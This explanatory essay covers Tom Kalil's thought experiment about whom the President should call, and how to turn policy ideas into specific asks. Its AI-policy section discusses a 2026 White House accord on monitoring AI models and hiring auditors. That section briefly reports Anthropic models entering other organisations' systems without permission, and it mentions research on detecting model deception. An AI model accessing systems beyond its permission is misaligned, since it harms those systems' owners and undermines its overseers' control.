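# Tom Kalil's question: what exactly would you ask the President for?

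## What Tom Kalil asked his visitors, and why

Tom Kalil worked on science and technology policy in the White House for 16 years, first for President Clinton and later for President Obama. He has often described his meetings with the many people who came to tell him that their subject was extremely important and deserved more attention. Kalil would accept that for the sake of argument and ask what they wanted him to do. They would reply that he should make it a priority. When he asked what that would look like, many of them had no answer.

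To get past this, Kalil made up a thought experiment in which the President offers to phone anyone in the world for you. You have to say who he should call and what he should ask them to do. A good answer contains an "ask", a request that names who should act and what they should do that they aren't already doing, so "make it a priority" doesn't count because it describes no action.

How often visitors got stuck is unclear, because the only accounts are Kalil's own and they differ. In a 2022 post for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research nonprofit in Washington, Kalil wrote only that people "didn't always have a specific response". He told Greenberg (2023), in *Becoming a policy entrepreneur (with Tom Kalil)*, that visitors got stuck "a large percentage of the time". In a later podcast, Hear This Idea's *Tom Kalil on Institutions for Innovation (with Matt Clancy)*,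 he called the percentage "shockingly high".

### An office that had to persuade

Kalil came to government through election campaigns. In the summer of 1987 he volunteered for Michael Dukakis's presidential campaign, in the department that prepared the candidate on policy. Some of his bosses there brought him to Little Rock in the autumn of 1992 to write position papers for Bill Clinton. Clinton won, created a National Economic Council (NEC) to coordinate economic policy, and put Robert Rubin, an investment banker, in charge of it. Rubin asked the campaign staff whom to hire, and they suggested Kalil. He was 29 when he started, according to *Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

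He handled technology for the NEC, which had a staff of 20 to 30. He spent the Bush years at the University of California, Berkeley, building research programmes that crossed departments. After the 2008 election he ran Obama's transition team for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), then stayed on as a deputy to Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, until 2017. He has since worked in philanthropy. He was chief innovation officer of Schmidt Futures, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded, and now heads Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that helps donors find and fund scientific work.

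OSTP advises the President but has "relatively little formal authority", according to *Three Principles for Running a White House Office*, an interview in the newsletter Statecraft. Under Obama, the office grew from about 40 people to over 100, about 20 of whom worked for Kalil at any one time. In the Clinton years, he had a desk, a phone, a computer and a White House business card, but almost nobody reporting to him. He needed the agreement of people who ran their own agencies. The same was true outside science policy. MITRE (2021), a nonprofit that runs federal research centres, tells people who work in the President's executive office that they need to be persuasive because "top-down direction usually doesn't work".

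Kalil's ideas, too, came mostly from other people. He is a generalist with a degree in political science and economics, and he saw his job as listening to researchers, companies and investors for proposals that a president might support. The BRAIN Initiative, a federal programme to build better tools for studying the brain, began this way. In late 2011 and 2012, a group of scientists told him it was time to do for neuroscience what the Human Genome Project had done for genetics. Kalil asked other researchers whether the idea was premature. He then worked out that he needed the agreement of the heads of the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for speculative research. He couldn't compel any of them, but he told Hear This Idea that all three said yes, and so did Obama. Congress, which normally funds research one year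 at a time, gave the NIH part of the programme ten years of funding.

If the visitor hasn't found the three names, the staffer must, and a busy staffer will do that for only a few visitors. Kalil says he sometimes supplied the answer himself, and that it could take a game of twenty questions to bring out the kernel of a visitor's good idea. The thought experiment handed part of that work back to the visitor, though Kalil says only that it would "occasionally" draw out who, what, how and why.

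### Policy entrepreneurs and the 2017 essay

Kalil calls people who do this sort of work policy entrepreneurs. They spot a possible new or better policy and build the support needed to make it happen, much as a business founder spots something customers lack and builds a company to supply it. Some care about a single issue, like Jennifer Erickson on Kalil's OSTP team, who wanted to shorten the waiting list for organ transplants and would still be at her desk at midnight. Others, including Kalil, will take up a good idea from almost any field. They can work from outside government, though Kalil told Greenberg that an outsider will need at least one partner on the inside.

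Kalil (2017) described how he worked in *Policy Entrepreneurship at the White House*, an 18-page essay published in the journal *Innovations* the year he left the White House. The essay looks back on the science and technology initiatives that he and his colleagues helped to launch. In the opening, which The Living Library reprints, he explains that his team did much more than pitch ideas. They also weighed the options, made sure agencies carried out the President's decisions, and checked whether those decisions worked.

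The essay centres on twelve maxims for getting things done in large organisations. The Helen Brown Group, a consultancy that does research for fundraisers, went through them in two posts. The first six are to have an agenda of your own, ask interesting questions, make it easy for people to help you, work from the top down and the bottom up, know when to deal with many parties and when to deal with only one or a few, and make follow-up more likely. The other six are to recruit allies, think of the end at the beginning, put things in writing, use the calendar, prepare for standing meetings and keep adding to your toolbox. The consultancy liked nearly all of the advice but balked at the suggestion to go over the head of a colleague who keeps failing to deliver.

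Kalil told Wiblin and Harris that the essay discusses the question about the President's phone calls, but it is not one of the twelve. The same concerns appear in *Policy Entrepreneurship*, a guide from Renaissance Philanthropy, which Kalil now runs. *Policy Entrepreneurship* says a policy entrepreneur should know what public and private actions a goal requires, whom to convince, and why each step should cause the next.

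### The versions of the question

"What exactly would you ask the President for?" is a paraphrase. Kalil asks whom the President should call. The difference matters because the paraphrase lets a visitor ask for the President's attention, or for a speech about how serious the problem is. In Kalil's version, the President is already paying attention, wants to help and has the phone in his hand, so the visitor has to name someone for him to call and say what that person should do.

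Kalil has put the question in several ways, two of them in the 2019 interview. In the first, which he mentions while explaining how presidents bring people together, you are the President and can call anyone. In the second, the one he usually tells, you have 15 minutes in the Oval Office, and the President says that if you give him a good idea he will call "anyone on the planet". It can be a conference call, so you may name more than one person. Kalil changes the cause to suit his listener. For 80,000 Hours it was reducing existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

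The same interview includes an early version of the magic laptop thought experiment, in which any press release you write on the laptop comes true. The press release needs a headline that states the goal, some background, and a paragraph on what each participant has promised. Each promise follows the pattern "A does B, so C", where actor A takes action B to bring about result C. When Kalil wrote this up for the FAS in August 2022, he added the constraint that the organisations in the press release must plausibly be willing and able to act. A company, for instance, won't act directly against its shareholders' interests.

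| Date | Source | What you are told to imagine | Example cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Wiblin and Harris | You are the President and can call anyone | Science and technology education |
| April 2019 | Wiblin and Harris | The President will call anyone for you | Existential risk |
| April 2019 | Wiblin and Harris | Any press release you write comes true | None |
| August 2022 | Kalil | The same, if the actors are plausibly willing and able; the Oval Office version appears as a variant | None |
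| February 2023 | Greenberg | The President will call anyone for you | Behavioural science for problems such as depression and anxiety |
| Later | Hear This Idea | The President will call anyone for you | Metascience, the study of how research works and how to improve it |

The telephone exercise requires only a name and a request, whereas the laptop exercise requires a press release that also states the intended result of each action. The press release doesn't have to include the President, so the exercise suits goals that have little to do with Washington. Kalil thinks it is useful for any goal, especially one that needs several organisations to act together.

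### Directing and challenging

In most tellings, the President explains that he can call people who work for him, like the head of NIH, and direct them to act, but that he can only challenge people who run a foundation or a university. With the second group he relies on convening power, the ability to bring people together and challenge them to act.

Many national goals depend on the second kind of call. When Obama wanted more high schools to teach computer science, nobody in the federal government could make it happen. The United States has some 15,000 school districts and no education minister who sets a national curriculum. Obama's staff had to ask governors, superintendents, companies and foundations what each was prepared to do. A White House event helped by giving everyone a deadline for having a commitment ready.

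Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Kalil for 80,000 Hours, doubted that this works on businesses. He could imagine chief executives coming to the White House, responding politely and then doing what they had already planned. Kalil conceded much of this. A company will refuse a request that would cut its share price by 20 per cent, he said, and making it comply takes a law. His counterexample was a shortage of technical workers, which firms in the same region had been handling by poaching from one another. The White House brought the firms together and suggested that they work with training providers to produce more workers. The firms saw the sense in this, as each already had a reason to want it and the meeting gave them a way to do it together. Kalil thinks people also agree more readily when they can see others doing their part, because someone acting alone feels they are fighting a forest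 fire "with an eyedropper".

Presidential orders are less reliable than the thought experiment implies. Towards the end of an administration, an agency may have more presidential instructions than it can carry out, and it picks the ones it finds most doable. Kalil said that some agencies took an instruction seriously and others did the least they could get away with. Obama cared more about science and technology education than the Department of Education did, and it showed in how the department responded. So even a President's call to a subordinate is more likely to work if the subordinate likes the idea.

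### Why he asked it

Kalil gave Wiblin and Harris three reasons for the exercise. One concerns people's sense that they can influence events, which psychologists call agency. A White House aide can send the President a decision memo with a box marked "yes". If the President ticks the box and something then happens in the world, the aide starts to see much of the status quo as the result of what people did or failed to do, "as opposed to the laws of physics". Most visitors had never sent such a memo, and the government was opaque to them. Imagining the phone call lets them briefly take the aide's point of view.

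Kalil felt a sense of agency only about problems where identifiable people or organisations could make progress by doing something, such as passing a law or proposing a budget. He warns that this sense can make people overconfident, so that they push a solution without decent evidence that it will work or miss the harm it might do. As a corrective, he recommends James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, a book about grand government schemes that failed.

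He also compares his question to one that Richard Hamming, a researcher at Bell Labs, used to ask his colleagues. Hamming asked what the most important problems in their field were, and then what they were working on. Some of them found this annoying because the two answers didn't match. Kalil thinks that imagining 15 minutes in the Oval Office makes people focus on what matters most, since nobody would spend that time on a second-tier issue. This seems the weakest of his reasons, at least for the visitors he describes. They arrived convinced that their subject was important, and Kalil had granted the point before he asked them anything. The reason is stronger for somebody still choosing what to work on.

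The remaining reason is that most of the problems Kalil worked on were too big for any one organisation and needed a coalition. He argues that you can't build one until you can say who its members are and what "mutually reinforcing steps" you want them to take. This is also why the President offers a conference call. A visitor had to name some people and actions, even as a first guess, before the two of them could ask why each person would agree, who should approach them, and how to make it easy for them to say yes.

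## How to answer the question step by step

Kalil has given advice on answering his question in several interviews and blog posts. Put in order, it comes to eight steps. In the first four, you work out what to ask for, and in the other four, you try to get a government to act on it. You will often have to revise an earlier step because of what you learn in a later one. At step 4, for example, you may find that the agency you named at step 2 has no money.

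### Steps 1 to 4: writing the ask

The first step is to describe the result you want in words that would let a stranger tell whether it had happened. Kalil likes this quality in prize competitions. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a privately backed rocket that could carry three people 100 kilometres up twice in two weeks, so it was easy to tell whether a team had won. In the same way, "a treatment within three months of finding a new virus" is much easier to judge than "better pandemic preparedness". If the result you care about is decades away, you can choose an earlier step towards it. Kalil told Wiblin and Harris that people who hope to settle the solar system could begin by asking where the ice on the Moon is and how to turn it into fuel.

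Step 2 is to name the actor, down to the agency, office or firm, and the person if possible. Kalil told Greenberg on the podcast Clearer Thinking that "the government" is usually too broad, because particular departments and agencies do the work. When Kalil read about asteroids that might hit the Earth, he found that NASA was spending little on them. He raised this with NASA's leaders. The deputy administrator, Lori Garver, shared his interest, and NASA did more.

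The most senior actor isn't always the best one. Cabinet members and their deputies make many decisions that never reach the President, and a congressional aide in her twenties can matter a good deal if her boss chairs the right committee. Outside government, Kalil looks for organisations that many others have to follow. When Walmart said it would make its supply chain greener, some 180,000 suppliers had reason to take notice. Sometimes there is no obvious actor. A solar storm could destroy large transformers on the electricity grid, but power companies have no incentive to buy expensive spares, so you would have to decide whether to ask someone to force the companies to buy them or to pay them to do so.

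Step 3 is to write the action in the form "A does B, so C". One of Kalil's favourite policies fits this form. Drug companies had little reason to develop vaccines for diseases of the poor. Five countries and the Gates Foundation (A) promised to pay for millions of doses of a vaccine at a set price if it proved safe and effective (B), so that poor countries would get it without the usual delay of 10 to 15 years (C). Kalil credits this promise with ending the delay.

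You have to check that A isn't already doing B, and you need evidence that B will bring about C. Kalil usually consulted several experts, gave more weight to those with no record of overselling, and worked out why they disagreed. He didn't always get it right. The government once agreed to fund flat-panel displays to win back a market that Japan and Korea dominated, but he doesn't think much came of it.

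Step 4 is to test separately whether A is willing and whether A is able, because the two problems have different remedies. Someone who is able but unwilling needs a better reason, or needs to hear it from somebody else. The reason can be small. Some agencies badly wanted their own representative to introduce the President at an event, and Kalil's team was happy to give up the slot.

If A is willing but not able, you need to find someone who can remove the obstacle. Kalil told Statecraft that when an agency had nobody to work on an initiative, his team asked whether it had the budget to hire an expert. If it didn't, they asked whether it would provide a desk and a phone for someone who would come at no cost to the agency.

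You should also look for people who could stop A. Kalil found nanotechnology easy to promote in 1999 and 2000 because hardly anyone outside the science agencies had heard of it, so nobody was against it. The fight among telecommunications companies over a 1996 law left far less room for new ideas.

### Step 5: choosing a tool

If A is in the federal government, you then have to decide how the President could help. Kalil told Clearer Thinking that he relied on five tools.

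| Tool | Kalil's example | Who else has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Authority for every agency to offer prizes of up to $50 million | Congress |
| Budget | Nanotechnology research, $38 billion by 2023 | Congress |
| Executive action | The International Entrepreneur Rule, which lets foreign founders come to the United States to build companies | The agency with the legal power |
| Convening | Computer science in more high schools | Everyone the President invites |
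| Recruitment | The US Digital Service, created after the failed launch of the health insurance website healthcare.gov | The recruits |

A sensible first question is whether anyone already has the legal power to do what you want. If so, executive action will probably be quickest. The International Entrepreneur Rule came about this way, after it became clear that Congress wouldn't pass an immigration law. Renaissance Philanthropy calls it a common myth that policy change requires legislation, and cites an immigration rule that increased the use of O-1 visas, which are for people of extraordinary ability, by 30 per cent. You need Congress if nobody has the power, if the plan needs new money, or if it has to survive a successor who opposes it. Convening suits problems like the school curriculum, where no federal official is in charge. Recruitment suits cases where the government has the power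 and the money but lacks people with the skills.

### Steps 6 and 7: the paper and the date

Government decisions take effect through documents, so step 6 is to find out which document your ask requires. Presidents sign executive orders, regulators publish proposed rules, and funding agencies issue requests for proposals. You may need more than one document. For a research programme that several agencies share, Renaissance Philanthropy suggests a joint request for proposals and a memorandum that allows any of the agencies to fund the winners.

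The next step is to find out who owns the paper, meaning who has the draft on their screen. Kalil got a line into the State of the Union address, the President's annual speech to Congress, by talking to the speechwriter. He told Statecraft that the hard part was building that relationship. For the President's budget, the people to convince are at the Office of Management and Budget.

It's best to offer to write the first draft yourself. When Kalil wanted his boss, John Holdren, to persuade a cabinet member, Kalil drafted the email and Holdren generally sent it. Most outsiders don't know a presidential speechwriter, but they can still write the draft and look for someone who knows someone who does.

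Step 7 is to find a date that will force a decision. If the President is speaking about your project in two weeks, you can tell everyone involved their part has to be ready by then. One Clinton project, NetDay, came together at the last minute because the President wrongly believed somebody had already organised it and decided to announce it in person. Other dates come round every year, such as the State of the Union, the President's budget and the annual defence bill. You can then choose a date and work backwards from it.

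You can't schedule a crisis, but you can prepare for one. The political scientist John Kingdon used the term "policy window" for a short period when a proposal can get onto the agenda. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that Kingdon thought problems, policy ideas and politics mostly develop separately, and that a window opens when a crisis or a policy entrepreneur brings them together.

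Kalil used such a window during the Ebola crisis. He knew that DARPA, the defence research agency, was working on a faster alternative to vaccines. Its researchers would identify the antibodies of someone who had survived a disease, then make a piece of genetic material that causes other people's bodies to produce them. The White House was about to ask for emergency money to contain Ebola, and Kalil got some funding for this work added to the request. He thought the work might help with Ebola, but he wanted it funded mainly for the next epidemic.

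He could do this because he had already been briefed on the programme. Policy entrepreneurs have often championed a solution for years before a window opens, according to *Bring on the Policy Entrepreneurs* in Issues in Science and Technology, so it makes sense to finish the first six steps before you need them. Elections at least give some notice. By October 2024, before anyone knew who would win, the FAS had worked with more than 100 people on proposals for the next administration, as it reported in *How Policy Entrepreneurs Can Seize the Presidential Transition Opportunity*.

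### Step 8: planning for a yes

Kalil used to think the work ended with the announcement. He came to see the announcement as "maybe a third of the way through", with at least as much effort still needed to carry out the policy. An agency may lack the staff, or run into a problem and not mention it, while the White House assumes all is well. Kalil's remedy is to leave time in every meeting to agree on the next step, to tell people to get in touch if they are stuck, and to check on them if they don't.

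You also need to know who will do the work and what they may risk by doing it. Gustetic, who worked for Kalil at OSTP, warns in *Scaling Up Policy Innovations in the Federal Government* (2018) that officials who champion ideas that threaten the status quo often take a high professional risk.

For policies that need to last, Kalil has another thought experiment, in which everyone who came in with the current administration leaves and you ask what happens the next day. The policy is more likely to survive if career civil servants think it is a good idea, or if Congress has made it law.

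### An example with numbers: DARPA

Suppose you want a faster response to engineered pathogens (germs deliberately made more dangerous), and you think the answer is more research. You could go to DARPA or the National Science Foundation (NSF), but Kalil would have you ask them for different things because their budgets work differently.

DARPA's projects last about four years, so about a quarter of its budget can go to new projects each year. When Kalil explained this in 2019, the budget was $3.5 billion, which made that quarter roughly $0.9 billion. By contrast, the NSF funds fields like physics indefinitely. It won't drop condensed matter physics to make room for your idea, so you would usually have to persuade the Office of Management and Budget and Congress to give it more money.

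The sums are larger now. DARPA puts its 2026 budget at $4.322 billion, which by the same rule would free about $1.1 billion. The President has requested $5.039 billion for 2027, but in mid-November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee still had only a draft of the defence spending bill. The rule is rough because it assumes that projects are similar in size and end at a steady rate.

Kalil thinks that asking DARPA's director to start a programme on engineered pathogens misunderstands how the agency works. New programmes come from programme managers, whom DARPA appoints for two years with a possible extension to four, according to *What is a Program Manager?*. Applicants have to answer the *Heilmeier Catechism*, eight questions devised by a former director, starting with what they are trying to do, explained without jargon. So the way to get the programme started is to find a first-rate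 scientist who has a good idea, can answer the questions and would move to Washington for four years.

The full answer might be: "Dr X applies to DARPA with a plan for faster antibody treatments, and the director hires her and funds the plan, so that doctors have a treatment when a new pathogen appears." The President would call Dr X first and then the director, because the director would want to know who was going to run the programme.

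Even then, you may not get the programme you had in mind. A former DARPA programme manager told Statecraft that the biggest part of the interview process is pitching a programme, but he reckoned that nine times out of ten candidates end up running a modified version or something else entirely. Managers must also persuade the director to fund whatever they settle on. So it would be wise to choose a Dr X who cares about pathogens as well as her plan.

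### Why prize authority needed a law

Kalil's work on prizes shows how much the choice of tool can matter. An incentive prize lets an agency set a goal and pay whoever reaches it, without having to pick the winning team or method. Under Clinton, Kalil helped DARPA get the authority to offer prizes, which it used for races between self-driving cars. Under Obama, he wanted every agency to have that authority. Put in his own format, the request is that Congress give all agencies the authority to offer prizes of up to $50 million, so they can pay for solutions to problems they don't know how to solve.

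He preferred a law because a new administration that disliked prizes could have repealed an executive order by itself, but would need Congress to change a law. Agencies had used the authority more than 800 times by 2019, two years into the next presidency, and Kalil put the figure at "well over 1000" in 2023. These numbers show that the policy lasted, though they don't measure how many of the prizes solved anything.

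After the law passed, agencies still needed help using it, so Kalil looked for someone to lead a network of officials across the government who would provide that help within their agencies.

### Four ways an ask goes wrong

An ask has no actor if its subject is "we", "society" or "the government". It helps to work out which person the President would call.

Requests like "make it a priority", "recognise the importance of" and "pay more attention to" don't name an action. They also ignore that giving one issue priority means giving others less attention. Late in one administration, Kalil's team learned that part of the government would concentrate on three things, and that anyone who wanted a fourth would have to take it up with the President's chief of staff. If you want your issue to be a priority, you should be able to say what the agency would stop doing.

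A report is a more tempting answer, since writing one is at least an action, but the plan shouldn't end on publication day. It should also name the person who will use the report and the decision they will make with it. Kalil told Statecraft about people who came to OSTP wanting to identify the gaps in federal research on some subject. They would hold workshops, write a draft, get every agency to clear it and put it online. He would ask what happened next. He has nothing against research agendas, but publishing a report doesn't solve a problem by itself.

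The last fault is that nobody can carry out the plan. A sign of this is a plan that ends with a signature. Kalil thinks policymakers are prone to this fault because they tend to come from law, economics, campaigns and think tanks, and few have run operations. If an agency lacks the people to carry out an idea, he would either drop the idea or make hiring them part of the plan.

### The policy readiness checklist

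Engineers at NASA and the Defense Department rate how close a technology is to being usable. Kalil applied the idea to policies in FAS's *Increasing the “Policy Readiness” of Ideas*, which consists of 12 questions and has no levels or scores.

About half of the questions cover the same ground as the eight steps, including who must act, what documents they need, who supports the idea and whether anyone can implement it. The rest concern things that a caller with the President on the line could easily skip:

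- why this is a job for government at all, and whether government might make it worse
- what causes the problem, and what earlier attempts or other countries can teach
- how to measure progress without encouraging people to cheat, like a police chief who reclassifies violent crimes to improve the figures
- whether a small pilot could provide early evidence
- how a speechwriter would explain the idea to the public.

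Renaissance Philanthropy has since published a version with 13 questions, which splits the first question in two. The checklist takes much more work than the phone call, so it would make sense to start with the call and save the checklist for ideas that survive it.

### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence for this approach is the testimony of practitioners, especially Kalil. He has an impressive list of successes, but he doesn't say how many visitors came with a precise ask and failed anyway. Wiblin and Harris also point readers to a case study of how he worked at OSTP, by Linda Hill and Allison Wigen of Harvard Business School. But a study of one man's work can't show how vaguer requests would have fared if he had handled them.

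Part of the claim hardly needs testing, since an official can't carry out a request that contains no action. It is harder to know whether being specific makes a yes more likely. Kalil grants that you can have some influence just by saying that an issue is important, though he expects you to have more with an ask. People who arrive with a detailed ask have usually studied the agency and met some of its staff, which would help them however they phrased the request. Luck and timing matter too, as with Ebola. To isolate the effect of being specific, you would have to give similar officials specific and general requests on the same subject and see which ones they acted on.

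## The question applied to AI policy

In their 2019 interview, Robert Wiblin asked Kalil how to get a government to act on risks that voters find hard to picture. Wiblin said people can imagine an asteroid and a missile to stop it, but AI is more abstract. Kalil gave an example of a specific request. A critical mass of AI researchers could say that the government should double its spending on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and specify the research directions and what the work would cost. Kalil said that not every researcher would have to sign. He thought such a group could make a significant difference if it had a champion inside the government.

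Kalil's two conditions were that the request mustn't clash badly with something else that people value and mustn't cost tens of billions of dollars. Research funding, which Kalil had picked, meets both fairly easily. Many other AI proposals fail the first, because a rule that slows down AI companies clashes with the desire for economic growth and the fear of falling behind China.

His example is also unfinished. It needs to name a particular agency instead of "the government", because agencies fund research in different ways, as the comparison of DARPA and the National Science Foundation showed. It also needs a starting figure for "double", since doubling $20 million is a small request, while doubling $2 billion would mean a fight in Congress. A finished version might be: "Congress gives the National Science Foundation an extra $50 million a year for research on these five problems, so that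 developers have reliable ways to detect when a model is deceiving them." The last clause is the hardest to defend, since nobody can promise that the research will succeed.

Kalil also suggested presenting the request by starting from problems that policymakers already recognise. When Britain's National Health Service judged hospitals on their waiting times, he said, patients spent longer being driven around in ambulances. An AI system that pursues a single measure can go wrong in a similar way. Kalil thought this comparison would seem less abstract than a warning about systems that repeatedly improve themselves.

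### Would the call have been wasted?

Some people who worried about AI risk concluded from the interview that anyone who got 15 minutes in the Oval Office to discuss existential risk would be wasting the President's time. As they understood Kalil, a president rarely invents plans, but gets the country to act on plans that other people have worked out. In 2019 they thought their field had no such plan. They didn't understand well enough how very powerful AI would be built, so they had no detailed rules for governments to agree on and no research projects waiting only for money. They also didn't need the President to call the heads of the leading AI companies, because people they knew could already reach them.

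The government can always pay for scholarships or a research institute, but that answer would fit any subject, and setting up a committee is a well-known way to avoid acting on one. Kalil's proposal is better because it comes with research directions and a price. But it works only if researchers can supply them, which the pessimists doubted.

Other people objected that a president needs to do more than coordinate, because getting others to act is itself a job that somebody has to do. A phone call and a press conference may be enough if everyone involved will do roughly what they normally do as part of a joint initiative, but they won't be enough if people's normal behaviour is the problem or the work has to meet an exacting standard. AI safety may involve both difficulties. A company racing to release a model would have to change its behaviour, and a safeguard that works nine times out of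 ten may be useless against a determined attacker.

Kalil knew that announcing a policy is only part of the work, but he tends to describe his successes by the money committed and the powers used. When Wiblin asked what products the nanotechnology programme had led to, Kalil pointed to denser computer chips and energy storage, without saying how much of that progress the programme had caused. Judging success in AI safety by the size of the budget would be risky.

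### Turning AI proposals into asks

By 2025, some of the people lobbying for AI safety laws had a different complaint, which was that they had plenty of ideas but few in a form that an official could use. One idea was for the government to require owners of advanced AI chips to register where the chips are. A more useful version is for the Department of Energy to hire three full-time staff to collect and analyse annual reports on the location of all A100 and H100 chips, two Nvidia models made for AI.

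An official can act on the second version because it names a department and implies a budget of three salaries. It's also easier to criticise, because you can ask whether three people are enough, why the job belongs to the Department of Energy, what law would make owners report, and why the list leaves out newer chips. It still doesn't state a result, and a list of chips makes nobody safer until somebody uses it. You could add "so that officials know who has enough chips to train a dangerous model", but then you'd have to say what the officials would do when they found such an owner.

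Writing the actual document exposes problems that you can skip in a policy paper. Anyone who drafts a bill to create an AI safety office has to decide where to put it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which seems the natural home, writes standards and doesn't regulate anyone. The document can also be much smaller than a bill. Companies sometimes say that competition law makes it risky for them to agree on safety standards with their rivals. The ask could then be: "The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division signs a letter saying that it won't prosecute companies for agreeing on minimum safety standards, so that their lawyers have less reason to block the talks."

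In September 2026, a group of advocates asked the President for something almost as simple. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the administration to publish its voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced AI systems. The framework supported an executive order of 2 June. The President could grant the request without Congress, new money or any company's agreement, because his administration had the document.

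### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump came close to acting out Kalil's thought experiment, except that he had the people he wanted at a table in the White House. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's new term for AI. As far as anyone has said, the accord wasn't an answer to Kalil's question, but it can be tested like one.

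It is clear who would act, because six companies made the promises and the people who signed had the authority to see that their companies kept them. The six don't include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer, so the accord can't by itself deal with a risk that any one developer could create.

The actions were less clear at first. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document describes four layers of checks:

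- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

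None of this had a deadline at first. The administration set up an AI task force, which had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on deadlines with them. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, attended. Each company has until 31 December 2026 to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

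Kalil would recognise the use of a meeting to set deadlines, and the two months of work between the announcement and the first dates. But the dates cover only the early steps. The pledges are still voluntary and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the audit hasn't started.

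The companies also made a weaker promise about the most important part of the plan, the board committee that could force managers to act on bad news from an auditor. They agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, but said only that they "will aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January to review whether they are complying.

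Readers have to piece together the intended result from the accord's text. One aim is to stop models from hacking or getting into technical systems in unintended ways. The companies had good reason to want this. Mascellino lists four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems without permission, as well as testing incidents at OpenAI and Meta. The accord also covers risks involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. In Kalil's format, the accord might read: "Six companies monitor their models and pay outsiders to check the monitoring, so that they find and fix dangerous behaviour before it does harm."

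The weakest part of that sentence is the step from the action to the result. An audit helps only if the auditor has enough access and skill to find a problem, and if the company then fixes it. You would want to know what happens to a model that fails the audit, and who outside the company is told.

### Three other ways to ask

Two more proposals from the autumn of 2026 help show what the accord asks for and what it avoids. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. At the end of November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The table also includes the letter about the review framework.

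| Proposal | Who acts | What they do | Intended result | Willing and able? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition letter | The President | Publishes the framework for reviewing advanced AI | The public can see how the reviews work | Able; the letter had to persuade him |
| White House accord | Six companies | Monitor their models and hire auditors | Companies find and fix dangerous behaviour | Willing to sign and able to start |
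| Sanders–Casar bill | Congress | Bans superintelligent AI and pauses advanced development | Nobody under US law builds it | Able, but hasn't passed the bill |
| Altman–Brockman proposal | AI developers | Agree on limits, and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards | Abilities don't outrun safeguards | Only if rivals join and all accept a way to measure ability |

The bill is the most demanding of the four, and it names Congress, the one body that could bind every company in the country. You could answer Kalil's question by having the President call the leaders of Congress, but you'd then have to explain why they would agree to pass the bill. A ban would also have to define superintelligence well enough for a court to apply it.

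Altman and Brockman's proposal has a different gap. Each company has a reason to agree to a limit if it believes its rivals will stop there too, but otherwise it has a reason to carry on. A conference call with the President might help, since everyone on the line would hear the others commit. The companies would still need to agree on a measure that is hard to game and on someone to judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

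### Will the companies do what they agreed to?

Wiblin's doubts about promises that companies make at the White House apply fairly strongly to the accord. Before the administration released it, Gold and Talcott (2026) wrote in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that it raised questions about enforcement. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements.

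Kalil's rule was that a request against shareholders' interests needs a law, just as nobody lets drivers choose their side of the road.

Most of the accord's early steps are on the easy side of that line. A safety team and an auditor cost little compared with training a leading model, and a company whose model breaks into someone else's computers may face lawsuits and angry customers. The companies also had other reasons to attend. Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

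The hard case comes later, once the model is finished. Suppose an auditor reports in March that it is unsafe, and a rival is about to release a similar one. Fixing the problem would take three months, and the company might lose a large share of its customers. The request now goes against the shareholders' interests, at least in the short run, and by Kalil's own rule a voluntary promise is a poor tool in that case. The promise is weaker still because the company chose the auditor and pays for the audit.

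The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. The voluntary stage could make this easier. Companies that already have safety teams and auditors would lose less from a law requiring them, and might even want one so that their competitors have to bear the same costs. But the accord could also weaken the case for legislation by letting politicians say they have dealt with the problem. The outcome probably depends on what the first audits find and whether anyone outside the companies sees the results.

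Somebody in the government would need to keep asking. The Straits Times reported that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, and either the board or the task force could do this. In February 2027, they could ask each company who its auditor is, what the auditor was allowed to examine, when the report is due and what has changed because of the audit. A company that had done nothing would struggle to answer the last question.

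Failing to follow up also weakens a president's convening power, which depends partly on people expecting others to do their part. If several companies miss their deadlines and nothing happens, the next executives to get such a call will have less reason to take it seriously.

### What if the ask is a mistake?

A good answer to Kalil's question names a specific action, but that action can still be wrong. Wiblin told Kalil that people in the effective altruism community often have policy ideas but can't predict the effects, and worry that the policies will backfire in ways they haven't thought of. This makes them reluctant to recommend anything.

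Kalil suggested starting with no-regrets policies, measures that look worthwhile under nearly every view of how the future will go. He took the term from climate policy and gave the example of cutting fossil fuel subsidies. For AI, he proposed training more people who understand both the technology and policy, because he found it hard to imagine a scenario where that would be bad.

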